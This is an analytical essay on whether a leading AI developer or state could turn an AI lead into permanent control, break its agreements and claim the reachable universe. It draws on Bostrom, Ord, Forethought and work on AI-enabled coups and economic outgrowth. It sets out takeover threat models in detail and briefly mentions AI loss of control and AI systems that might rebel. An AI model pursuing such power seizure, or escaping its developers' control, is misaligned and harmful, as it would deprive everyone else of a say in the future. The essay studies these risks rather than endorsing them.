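# Whether control of the accessible universe could lead an AI developer to break its agreements, and whether it could justify doing so

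## The argument and the terms it uses

One concern about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is that whoever first controls a system far more capable than any human might take power over everyone else, make that power permanent, and decide what becomes of every star and galaxy that spacecraft from Earth could reach. To gain that much control, a company or state might break its agreements with rivals and exploit other people. Some people also ask whether stakes that large could justify doing so.

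The argument uses premises from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his essay "Astronomical Waste" (2003) he argued that, on many views of what has value, a civilisation loses an enormous amount for as long as it leaves the resources of space unused. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014) he asked whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead of the others to dictate the future. Bostrom did not conclude that anyone should seize control of the future or of space's resources. In the essay he advised utilitarians to put safety well ahead of speed, and in the book he proposed a "common good principle". According to *Superintelligence 28*, a post from an online reading group on the book, the principle is that people should develop superintelligent AI only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Anyone who argues from his premises to a conclusion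 about broken agreements must also make assumptions about what the leading developer wants and what it has to fear.

### The five steps

Call any person, company, state or coalition that can decide as one an *actor*. The argument then goes like this:

1. An actor with a large enough lead in AI can turn that lead into control over everyone else.
2. The actor can make its control permanent.
3. What it controls then includes the *accessible universe*, the part of space that craft launched from Earth could still reach, given cosmic expansion.
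4. The actor values all of this far more than what it would get by cooperating.
5. Once the actor is in control, nobody can punish it for what it did to get there.

So the actor breaks its agreements, and it exploits other people wherever that helps.

Step 1 is about *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) imagine cheap machines that can replace almost all human labour, including research, so that early superintelligent systems quickly build better ones. This is usually called an *intelligence explosion*, a period of very fast progress in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Bostrom and his co-authors assume this scenario to examine what would follow from it, and they say they do not argue that it is likely.

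An actor has a *decisive strategic advantage* when its lead is large enough that it could overpower all others. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry, the advantage is relative to the opposition, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that dominating others may be much harder than destroying them, because a dominant actor may need to be safe from every attack that others can mount now or later.

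No historical case is clear-cut. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another post from the reading group, one reader suggested that the United States may have had such an advantage when it alone had the atomic bomb. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. KatjaGrace wrote that even if the United States could have dominated the world, any small group inside it would have found that hard to do. This matters for the definition of an actor, because a country with a decisive lead is a single actor only to the extent that its officials, soldiers and engineers go along with one decision.

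The central term in step 2 is *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, internal or external, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a universal moral code that enforced itself and coordinated behaviour across the whole of world society. It seems to follow that an agreement among rivals to share the benefits of AI would also be a singleton if it were strong enough that nobody could ever break it. The argument is therefore about who controls a singleton and how they gained control, rather than whether one exists.

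*Lock-in* occurs when values or institutions hold so firmly that they persist for a very long time. Bostrom thought that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop internal challenges from emerging. Those technologies did not exist when he wrote. He was more definite about why permanence would matter. A bad singleton would face none of the pressures that can correct a badly run state today, such as loss of ground to competitors, emigration, possible intervention by neighbours, and ideas from elsewhere.

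If steps 1 and 2 hold, step 3 mostly needs time. Bostrom and colleagues argue that superintelligence would speed the approach to *technological maturity*, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum, and that self-replicating spacecraft could then reach and settle other star systems. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 8* describes the book's "wise singleton", which is patient, careful about risks to its survival and free of opponents. Such a singleton would need only roughly human intelligence to take over much of the accessible universe, which by the book's estimate could support at least 10^58 emulated human lives. The takeover depends mostly on the singleton having no opponents. If steps 1 and 2 fail, other actors can launch spacecraft too. By Bostrom's definition, even a government of the whole Earth is not a singleton while independent space colonies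 exist within its reach.

Step 5 also depends on the first two steps, and it covers less than it appears to. An actor can defect after it has won, by refusing to share when nobody can do anything about it. It can also defect before it wins, for instance by secretly training a system during an agreed pause, when its rivals can still find out and retaliate. Defecting early is a gamble, because the actor escapes punishment only if the attempt succeeds.

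One way for the gamble to fail is *loss of control*, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and they cannot stop it. An owner who rushes and loses control of the system wins nothing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats human takeover, "by whoever controls superintelligence", and takeover by the AI itself as separate challenges. The five steps are about human takeover and assume that the system does what its owner wants.

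### The same worry inside the industry

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made part of this argument in public. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reports a September 2026 post on X in which he named two ways that AI progress could go very badly. Humans could lose control of AI, or AI could concentrate enormous power in one person, company or country. Altman wrote that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used an extraordinarily powerful AI to "impress their worldview onto everyone else". He called the way between the two dangers a "narrow middle path".

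Altman named the same two dangers on a podcast, according to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, and said the world is much better off with multiple AI efforts in competition. Competition makes it harder for any one of them to end up on top, but it also makes his other danger worse. As Bostrom's book describes, when the first project to succeed stands to gain a great deal, every project has a reason to skimp on safety in order to win.

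Altman runs one of the few companies that could plausibly be the actor in step 1, so he is well placed to know what developers think is possible. He also has an obvious interest in the public fearing a monopoly by somebody else. His remarks show at most that the head of a leading developer sees steps 1 and 4 as real possibilities for some person or company. He did not mention space in either set of remarks, or claim that anybody would break an agreement to get such power.

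### Would an actor defect, and would it be right to?

People draw two conclusions from the five steps, and either can be true without the other. One is the prediction that an actor in this position would defect, and the other is the claim that defecting might be justified.

The American nuclear monopoly shows why predicting an act is different from justifying it. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, before it had a bomb of its own. Even if he was right that an attack was justified, the United States did not attack, so anyone who had predicted an attack would have been wrong. If Stalin had held the monopoly instead, one could have confidently expected him to use it and still thought it monstrous for him to do so.

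Step 4 means something different for each conclusion. For the prediction, "values" is meant psychologically, and the question is what the company or government wants and whether it acts on what it wants most. For the justification, the question is whether the outcome would be good, regardless of who wants it, and whether its goodness outweighs the duty to keep an agreement and the wrong of exploiting people. A dictator who wants to fill the galaxies with statues of himself satisfies step 4 in the psychological sense, but this does nothing to justify his actions.

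The prediction has its own gap, because an actor can want something very much and still refuse to do what it takes to get it. Bostrom makes this point in a passage of *Superintelligence* quoted in the blog post *Quote of the week* (2014). People and organisations may rule out certain acts whatever the consequences, or settle for an outcome that is good enough, and they often seem to be acting out a role or an identity rather than maximising anything. He contrasts them with AI systems, which need not behave in any of these ways. A reader of KatjaGrace's post applied this to the atomic case. The reader thought the United States would probably have refused an even gamble between world hegemony and destruction, while an AI that wanted the reachable universe and had no aversion to risk and no moral rules might accept it.

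American restraint in the 1940s may be a poor guide for another reason. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the strategic logic of von Neumann's proposal sound and attributes the American refusal to ordinary decency. It argues that superintelligence would also be a decisive advantage, but that its owner might be able to use it for a "bloodless regime change". If horror at killing millions of people held the Americans back, an actor that could win without killing anyone would have less to restrain it. This strengthens the prediction that a developer might break its agreements. It also removes one objection to the claim that breaking them could be justified, but the developer would still be breaking a promise and denying everyone else a say in the future.

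Bostrom and colleagues offer arguments relevant to both sides of the moral question. They restrict their policy advice to what would still be desirable if everyone followed it. If superintelligence gave actor A more reason to harm B, and B more reason to harm A, the general advice would be for both to put more effort into attacking each other, which nobody would want. This shows why defection is bad public advice. It does not settle what A may do when B cannot strike back, and an actor convinced that its own values are correct will deny that the two positions are symmetrical. In the same paper, they allow that it could become more important to favour paths of development that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which that actor could use to stabilise the world if rivals were about to fail catastrophically at coordinating. An actor could cite that reason without being greedy, or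 use it to hide greed.

### Terms for agreements and gambles

A *cooperative arrangement* is any agreement, pledge or shared practice by which rivals limit their actions or promise to share their gains. This includes treaties between states and the pledges AI developers have made to the public. *Defection* is breaking such an arrangement to gain at the other parties' expense.

The *commitment problem* arises when a deal that every party sincerely wants today fails because one side will later have reason and power to break it. A commenter on *Superintelligence 28* described a version of it, predicting that everyone would favour the common good principle until superintelligence was complete, and that a party with an advantage would then be unlikely to share. The commenter blamed human nature, but even parties who are not especially wicked face the problem if power will shift after they sign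 and everyone can see the shift coming.

*Moral trade* is an exchange that parties with different moral views each consider an improvement. For example, if one party cares most about preserving life on Earth as it is and another cares most about founding new societies in distant galaxies, each can concede what matters less to it, and both can end up better off than if they had fought.

How much an actor would demand to keep an agreement depends on how it values resources. An actor with *linear value* values every unit of resources equally, while an actor with *diminishing returns* values each further unit less than the one before. This difference affects the *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed amount that an actor finds as good as a given gamble. Let x be a share of the accessible universe, from 0 to 1, and let u(x) be its value to the actor, with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. For a gamble that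 gives the actor everything with probability p and nothing otherwise, the certainty equivalent c is the share for which u(c) = p.

| How the actor values a share x | Certainty equivalent of an even chance of everything |
| --- | --- |
| u(x) = x (linear value) | 1/2 |
| u(x) = √x (diminishing returns) | 1/4 |
| u(x) = x^(1/10) (steeply diminishing returns) | about 1/1,000 |

If defecting offers a 50% chance of the whole universe, only the last of these actors would accept a guaranteed tenth of it instead. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* relies on the same effect when it proposes that developers could make an AI system so averse to risk that it would cooperate rather than rebel in return for a very small payment, perhaps ten cents a day. Nobody can choose the preferences of a company's founder or a head of government in this way.

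In the passage that the blogger quoted, Bostrom observed that a person will typically not stake all her capital on an even chance of doubling it, and that a state will typically not risk all its territory for a ten per cent chance of a tenfold expansion. In both cases the average result equals what the actor already has, so an actor that valued resources linearly would be indifferent. Refusing is a sign of diminishing returns, but an actor with diminishing returns may still accept the same odds for a much larger prize. For example, if the value it places on resources grows with their square root, it will refuse an even chance of doubling what it has but accept an even chance of more than quadrupling it. It will refuse an even chance of any prize, however large, only if the value it places on resources has a ceiling at no more than twice the value of what it has now.

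## How large the prize is and how much one actor would want all of it

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a spacecraft from Earth could never catch some galaxies. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that light leaving Earth today can eventually reach only galaxies that are now less than 16.5 billion light years away, so nothing anyone does from now on can affect anything farther out. Astronomers can in principle observe things up to 46.4 billion light years away, so less than 5% of the galaxies they can observe are still within reach. Ord and the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) both put the limit of reach at a redshift of about 1.8, where redshift measures how far the expansion has stretched a galaxy's light. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond that limit.

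Ord estimates that the limit encloses about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. This is the most that could be reached, because the estimate assumes travel at the speed of light.

### What spacecraft could reach

A craft that kept up a steady fraction of the speed of light could travel the same fraction of the distance that light can. Volume scales with the cube of distance, so at a tenth of light speed it could reach only a thousandth as much matter. Keeping up a steady speed is hard because the expansion of space gradually slows anything that coasts. The craft would need continuous thrust, or stops along the way to speed up again. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out the case where probes get one push at launch and then coast.

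| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Present distance of the farthest galaxy reached | Galaxies reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million |
| 80% | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million |
| 99% | 13.3 billion light years | 4.13 billion |

At half the speed of light, a coasting probe gets only about a quarter as far as light would.

Bostrom and colleagues give a figure of 10^18 to 10^20 reachable stars and credit it to Armstrong and Sandberg. It is not obvious how this fits with Armstrong and Sandberg's table, which counts galaxies. If each galaxy has the 2.5 × 10^11 stars that they give for the Milky Way, their probes would reach about 3 × 10^19 stars at half the speed of light and 10^21 at 99% of it. The first number is thirty times the low end of Bostrom's range, and the second is ten times the high end. The discrepancy matters less than it might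 seem, since even 10^18 stars would be more than a hundred million for every person now alive.

Reaching every accessible galaxy might take only the resources of one solar system. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and to automate any task they can perform. Their probe carries a payload of about 30 grams, which lands on an asteroid or planet and builds copies of itself from what it finds. To power the launch, machines would take Mercury apart over about 31 years and turn half of it into solar collectors. Sending probes to every reachable galaxy would then use between 24 minutes and six hours of the Sun's output, depending on the rocket. If the payload had to weigh 500 tons, which they consider a reasonable upper limit, the launches could take 11,400 years of sunlight, which is still short on a cosmic timescale. An actor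 in control of the solar system would therefore not need to settle for a few galaxies to save resources.

Bostrom estimates that the accessible universe could support 10^58 digital lives. According to *Superintelligence 8*, this figure is based on a capacity of at least 10^85 computational operations, or 10^27 per life. For biological humans, Bostrom and colleagues estimate about 10^35 lives over the remaining lifespan of the universe. The digital figure is 10^23 times as large, so most of the prize, measured in lives, depends on whether a mind running on a computer counts as somebody living a life.

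The estimates also assume very advanced engineering and no competitors in space. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, modelled what happens when one expanding civilisation sees another, and found that almost any plausible sighting would mean some limit on the observer's own expansion. Nobody has seen such a civilisation, but Ord shows that one spreading at close to the speed of light would become visible only shortly before it arrived, so the lack of sightings is weaker evidence that there are no competitors than it might seem.

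Ord's distances depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Measurements so far are consistent with this. If the model is badly wrong, the limit may not exist, or the universe's future may differ in some other way.

### What waiting costs

About three galaxies become unreachable every year. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, argues that this should not make humanity rush to develop intergalactic travel, because the yearly loss is only about one part in five billion. A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and a delay of a hundred million years about 2%. The losses become serious at around a billion years, when a fifth of the galaxies would be out of reach. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, would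 still be reachable.

Now compare this with a risk of ruin, meaning any outcome in which the prize is lost for good, such as human extinction. Suppose that waiting d years reduces the probability of ruin by δ. For an actor with linear value, waiting is worth it whenever

δ > d / 5,000,000,000.

A ten-year pause would be worth the delay if it lowered the chance of ruin by more than one in 500 million. Almost any safety measure would probably meet that threshold.

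Bostrom made the same kind of comparison in "Astronomical Waste" and estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. On Ord's figures, it would be worth a delay of about fifty million years, because expansion takes that long to put 1% of the accessible volume out of reach. So the size of the prize is a reason for caution, at least for an actor who cares about all of it and expects nobody else to take it in the meantime.

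Bostrom and colleagues point out that superintelligence might soon lead to technology that stops people dying of old age. People who care a great deal about their own or their families' survival may then want superintelligence to arrive in time to save them. A thirty-year pause would shrink the accessible universe by less than one part in a hundred million, but a 65-year-old head of government could lose everything he personally hoped for.

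A developer that pauses while a rival does not may lose all 20 billion galaxies to that rival, rather than to cosmic expansion. How bad this would be depends on what the rival would do with them. A developer that cared only about the result and expected its rival to use the galaxies just as well would have no reason to mind. I think most of the pressure to hurry must therefore come from fear of death or distrust of rivals, because the galaxies themselves provide almost none.

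### From size to motive

A prize of 10^21 stars is a strong temptation only to somebody who wants that many. Let u(r) be the value an actor places on an amount of resources r. With *linear value*, u(r) = r. With *logarithmic value*, u(r) = log r, every tenfold increase is worth the same, so going from 10 stars to 100 is as good as going from a billion to ten billion. With *bounded value*, u(r) can't exceed a fixed ceiling, however large r is. For example, u(r) = r/(r + k) approaches 1 as r grows and equals 1/2 when r = k.

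Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do.) Both countries believe that, without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and each puts its own chance at 50%. The winner would get 10,000 units and the loser would fall back to 1. Alternatively, they can agree now to take 5,000 each.

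With logarithmic value, using logarithms to base 10, the gamble is worth

½ × log(10,000) + ½ × log(1) = ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2,

and the amount whose logarithm is 2 is 100. So the certainty equivalent of the gamble is 100 units, and the equal split offers fifty times as much. Each side would accept anything above 100, which leaves 9,800 units to bargain over.

With linear value, the gamble is worth ½ × 10,000 + ½ × 1 = 5,000.5 units, and the split is worth 5,000. The gamble is worth half a unit more only because the loser in this example is left with one unit. If the contest had more than about a one in 10,000 chance of ruining both sides, a linear actor would prefer the split too.

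The table adds two more value functions. Its last column shows how much an actor would gain by taking the other side's half, as a share of the difference between losing and winning.

| Value of r units | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Gain from taking the second half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r (linear) | 5,000.5 units | 50% |
| √r | 2,550 units | 30% |
| log r | 100 units | 7.5% |
| r/(r + 10) (bounded) | 12 units | 0.1% |

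The certainty equivalent depends heavily on how much the loser keeps. If the loser kept 100 units instead of 1, it would rise from 100 units to 1,000 under logarithmic value. If the loser kept nothing, an actor with logarithmic value would accept any guaranteed amount, however small, because the logarithm falls without limit as r approaches zero. The function is implausible at that extreme, but it seems right that people would give up more to avoid a contest if they expected the loser to be destroyed.

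Forethought's numbers are tiny compared with the actual prize. Ord puts the power that humanity now uses at about 12 trillion watts, and the starlight of the 20 billion galaxies within reach at about 4 × 10^46 watts. Suppose an actor has an even chance of getting all that starlight, and otherwise gets only the power humanity uses today. If it values power logarithmically, it would be indifferent between that gamble and a guaranteed 7 × 10^29 watts or so, the output of roughly 1,700 Suns. Going from half the starlight to all of it would add less than 1% of the difference in value between losing and winning, compared with 7.5% in the smaller example. For this actor, then, a larger prize makes sharing more attractive. If the actor valued power linearly, the second half would be worth about half of that difference, whatever the size of the prize.

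### Whether people are soon satisfied

MacAskill and Moorhouse claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a guaranteed 20% of the resources is better than a 20% chance of all of them. Both options give the same amount on average, so the claim is true of any actor with diminishing returns. Bostrom and colleagues likewise expect most actors to have rapidly diminishing returns in wealth, and they think the same is plausible of power. They write that most people would much rather be certain of power over their own life than have a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of no power. This seems true of most people, but the argument relies on what readers already believe, and the people who run AI companies and governments are not a random sample.

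Economists often try to measure people's risk aversion by assuming the utility function u(r) = r^(1−γ)/(1−γ), in which returns diminish faster as γ rises. Linear value is the case γ = 0, the square root corresponds to γ = ½, and logarithmic value is the limit as γ approaches 1. Laboratory bets over modest sums often give values of γ below 1, while studies of saving and investment often give values above 1. In Forethought's example, raising γ from ½ to 2 lowers the certainty equivalent from 2,550 units to about 2.

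The measurements cover amounts from a few dollars to a household's savings. Applying them to the accessible universe means extending a curve more than thirty powers of ten beyond the data. They support the claim that ordinary people dislike large gambles with money, but they provide very little evidence about what a founder or a president would do if offered control of the universe.

Bostrom has suggested that the curve might flatten less than expected. Today a billionaire soon runs out of things that money can improve, but in future resources might buy extra lifetime or copies of oneself. If a second thousand years of life is as good as the first, more wealth could still be valuable to someone who is already very rich. The prospect of a longer life could also make selfish people patient. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who expect life extension soon after superintelligence may start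 to care about benefits in the very distant future, because they might be there to enjoy them.

Someone who only wanted to live longer would not need more than one of the accessible universe's 10^21 stars, though. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts and will shine for about ten billion years in total. A person using 10 kilowatts, roughly what an American uses now, could live on that energy for about 4 × 10^32 years if it could be stored.

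Copies of oneself are different, because there is no obvious limit to how many a person could want. Someone who thinks a million copies would be a million times as good for him values them linearly, yet is still selfish in a sense. It is unclear how common this attitude would be, since nobody has ever had the option. Many people might think of a distant copy as somebody else, like a twin, and care about it as they would about another person.

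Distance also limits what a selfish person can get. Even at the speed of light, a traveller needs about 30 billion years to reach the nearer half of the reachable galaxies, by Ord's calculation. A craft can return only if its destination is less than half as far away as the limit of reach, which leaves about 2 billion galaxies. Neither goods nor news could ever return to Earth from the other 18 billion or so, so a ruler who wanted obedience or tribute would get none from them. According to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a civilisation that values contact with all its parts likewise gains little by expanding beyond the largest cluster of galaxies held together by gravity, while one that does not care about contact can go on gaining.

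### Rank and victory

Diminishing returns describe some motives poorly. An actor that mainly wants to outrank everyone else might value the larger share at 1, a tie at ½ and the smaller share at 0. It would then value an even split exactly as much as an even gamble for the larger share. But if a rival offered it 49%, it would rather gamble, even at terrible odds, because 49% is worth nothing to it. No split between two such actors can give both of them a better result than a tie.

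The size of the universe adds very little to the desire to be first. Someone with that desire could be first on Earth, and could have wanted it just as badly before anyone knew that other galaxies existed. A great power that wants AI for the sake of rank may well be dangerous, whatever the size of the universe.

Supporters of an ideology can be harder to satisfy than linear actors. If they want everyone everywhere to live by its rules, holding half of the universe may be worth much less than half as much to them as holding all of it. For example, suppose they value a share x at x². A guaranteed share would then have to be √½, or about 71%, to be worth as much to them as an even chance of everything. Two such movements with even chances of winning would each demand 71% to give up the contest, which is more than the whole universe combined. If they value a share at x^10, each would demand 93%.

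This kind of motive makes it much more plausible that an actor would defect. The first section's example of a state that refuses to risk its territory for a chance at a tenfold expansion does not apply to people who regard partial success as failure. But many ideologies demand less. A religious community that wants a place where its members can live by their own law would be content with one planet and could leave the other galaxies to others. Whether someone with strong convictions would want everything therefore depends on what those convictions are.

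### The altruist's stronger motive

An impartial altruist, who gives the same weight to everyone's welfare wherever and whenever they live, may have a stronger motive to take everything than a selfish person does. Suppose the altruist thinks each additional happy life makes the world better by the same amount. Twice as many galaxies can support twice as many lives, so the altruist's value is linear in the number of galaxies. Taking the second half of the galaxies is worth 50% of the stakes to the altruist, but only 0.1% to the selfish actor with bounded value in the table. Forethought notes that impartial values may scale more linearly with resources than self-interested ones.

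The 18 billion galaxies from which nothing can return are useless to a ruler who stays at home, but to an altruist, happy lives there count for as much as happy lives anywhere else. Unlike the ruler, the altruist also does not need to be alive when the benefits arrive.

An altruistic leader might break an agreement for reasons that a greedier one would not have. A leader who wanted only comfort and admiration might easily be persuaded to settle for a few stars, but one sincerely devoted to filling the universe with happy people would want far more. This is awkward because people often hope that AI will be safe if whoever controls it cares about more than personal gain. Whether the altruist would be right to break the agreement is a separate question.

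The conclusion applies only to some altruists. An altruist who cares about people now alive but sees no value in creating new ones would be satisfied with relatively few resources. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of output would pay everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. Even if energy use grew in proportion, the whole economy would use less energy than 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

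To want everything, the altruist must also believe that the rival would use the resources worse. Let v be the value the rival would create with each unit, where the altruist would create 1. In Forethought's example, taking the rival's 5,000 units then gains 5,000 × (1 − v). If v is 0.9, the gain is 500, and if the rival would do just as well, it is zero. An altruist who thinks the rival would fill its galaxies with suffering would put v below zero, which makes the motive stronger. A selfish person wants the resources however well the rival would spend them, because wealth in other hands is of no use to him. The altruist's motive depends on a low opinion of the rival, which is easy to form, and people who have spent years competing with somebody are probably not the best judges of v.

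An altruist with linear value also has a lot to gain from bargaining with someone who is easier to satisfy. Suppose one side in the example has linear value and the other logarithmic. The logarithmic side would accept 101 units for certain. That would leave the altruist 9,899 without a fight, almost twice the average result of the gamble.

Forethought gives a related example in which the total amount of resources is uncertain. Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if resources are plentiful and 10 if they are scarce, with equal probability. Annie values resources linearly and Bob values them logarithmically, so he insures himself with her: he gives her 30 units if resources are plentiful, and she gives him 8 if they are scarce. Her average rises from 55 to 66, and his certainty equivalent rises from about 31.6 to 35.5. If resources are plentiful, Annie ends up with 130 of the 200 units because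 she got the extra 30 in a trade with Bob, who wanted them less.

Bargaining helps least when both sides are altruists of this kind and each thinks the other's ideal is worthless. Each has a certainty equivalent of 5,000.5 units, and there are only 10,000 to divide, so no split satisfies both. Fear of ruin could still lead them to a deal. If the contest had a 5% chance of destroying everything for both, each would accept about 4,750 units, leaving about 500 to bargain over, far less than the 9,800 available to two actors with logarithmic value.

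## How a lead in AI could become control over everyone else

In the previous section's gambles, the winner took everything. An AI model by itself gives its owner no territory, army or factories, so a lead in AI brings control over everyone else only if the owner can use it to get such things. A small group could use AI to take over a state from the inside, a country or company could outgrow the rest of the world economically, or a military power could find a way to disarm its nuclear rivals.

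### Ruling without people

Every ruler so far has needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can stall and workers can strike, so a small group that wants to seize a state normally has to win over or frighten many people who gain nothing from its success. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this obstacle by replacing the soldiers, officials and workers.

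For a lead in AI to become control over everyone else, AI systems must be able to do most of the work of governing, policing, fighting and running the economy, and somebody must have given them those jobs. The systems must also obey the people seizing control rather than the law. A head of government has legal authority over the army but may have to buy AI from a company, whose head has no army. Each may need the other's help, in which case either could block the attempt by refusing.

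As long as humans do most of the jobs in a state's army and civil service, they can refuse orders, as they have in the past. The danger comes once AI systems do most of those jobs, so a lot depends on how the state automates them. It could require systems that refuse unlawful orders, and buy them from several suppliers with no common owner. Plotters would then have to corrupt several systems at once.

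A lead in AI could also become control more slowly, without anyone plotting it. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers who get their money from oil can already ignore their people, and full automation could put every ruler in that position.

The plotters also have to trust the AI. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that anyone who uses AI to seize power must rely on it when they can't easily use humans to keep it in check. If the AI has aims of its own, the plotters will have given it control of a country. This risk should deter a careful plotter, although one who expects prison or death after losing office may take it anyway.

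A coup of this kind would give its leaders control of only one state, and other states would still have their own armies and AI. But the leaders could use that state's lead for their own ends, because obedient machines would have replaced the officials and soldiers whose cooperation they would otherwise need. It is doubtful that any small group inside the United States could have used the American nuclear monopoly this way.

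### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the leading country could get a decisive strategic advantage just by growing, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. An actor that got its advantage this way would have no promise to break unless it had already agreed to share its gains or limit its AI.

Countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, and if they all keep doing so, their relative sizes will stay the same. Today extra factories are of little use without extra workers, so full automation could speed up growth. Binder used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work, including building more machines. By this estimate, physical output could double in about a year, or in well under two years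 after allowing for construction delays. Growth would be slower at first, with electricity generation taking about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

Now take two economies of equal size. The leader automates in year 0, and its output doubles every year from then on. The follower stands still for two years and then doubles every 18 months. After t years, for any t above 2, the leader is larger by a factor of

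2^t ÷ 2^((t − 2)/1.5).

The leader holds 99% of their combined output when this factor reaches 99, which is about 2 to the power 6.63. So t − (t − 2)/1.5 = 6.63, and t is about 15.9 years. In the table, the follower's delay and doubling time vary, but the leader's output always doubles every year.

| Follower's delay | Follower's doubling time | Leader's share after 10 years | Year in which the leader reaches 99% |
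| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 1 year | 80% | never |
| 2 years | 1.1 years | 87% | 52.9 |
| none | 1.5 years | 91% | 19.9 |
| 2 years | 1.5 years | 96% | 15.9 |
| 2 years | 2 years | 98.5% | 11.3 |

A head start alone is not enough for the leader to reach 99%. In the first row, it makes the leader's economy four times as large as the follower's, and that ratio never changes. To get to 99%, the leader has to keep growing faster, and it is not obvious why it would once both economies run on similar machines. Binder's method gives comparable growth rates for other advanced economies, which suggests that the first two rows are more realistic than the last two.

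The leader in this example would also run into a limit on energy. By year 15.9 its output has grown about 60,000-fold. If it began with half of humanity's present energy use, and that use grew in proportion to output, it would need more than twice the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, so it would have to expand into space before it reached 99%.

Forethought's main argument supplies a reason why a leader might keep growing faster. Once machines replace workers, more output pays for more machine labour, which produces more output, so growth itself may speed up as an economy gets larger. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

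Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, k is a constant and the growth rate at any moment is k times current output. Suppose the leader starts with 60% of world output and grows at 10% a year at first. The rest of the world, with 40%, starts at 6.7%. The leader reaches 99% just before the end of year 10, when it has grown 196-fold and the others have only tripled. By then it would be doubling about every two weeks. The equation gives infinite output shortly afterwards, so it can't hold all the way, but Forethought thinks that an economy at the limits of technology could plausibly double within weeks. Most economists, as Forethought acknowledges, do not expect AGI to speed up growth by much.

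In this model the largest economy outgrows the others, and countries that trade freely count as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so everyone else would outgrow it if they traded together. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest without trading with them. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The eightfold rise has to apply to the ratio of the American economy to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, because eight times a quarter is more than total world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

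No country can make everything it needs, though. Making computer chips takes many specialised steps in different countries, and the United States would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, already knows. In Forethought's example, a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third, so the United States keeps its majority of world output. But this depends on everyone losing the same share. If a country with 60% of world output lost two thirds of it while the rest of the world lost only half, the two sides would end up with equal output. Cutting ties gradually would be less risky, but it would give other countries more time to build what they lacked.

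Forethought finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, built on training techniques from American companies. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1, which included a graph of performance against computing power, alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Phones, chips and robots are even harder to keep secret, because a foreign buyer can take them apart. In the example with two equal economies, if copying let the follower's economy double every 0.9 years instead of every 1.5, it would catch up with the leader's in year 20.

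The leader's own companies would also spread the technology. An American company with superintelligent AI would make a lot of money by telling workers in German factories how to build robots, and Germany would then have the robots. To prevent this, the government would have to block profitable sales, which would make its own citizens poorer in the short run. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. A group that had already used AI to take over the state would find this much easier, so a coup in the leading country would make economic domination by that country more likely.

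On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks would become rare after AI had replaced human researchers, because hardly any humans would know the secrets and a spy could not get a job in a data centre staffed by AI. The reader thought even a small country could then outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it. This may be right about research, but a buyer could still take a robot apart to learn how it works.

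A coalition could also split. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of the economy. Any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone invited to join the bloc should therefore worry about being in the next group to lose. A single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

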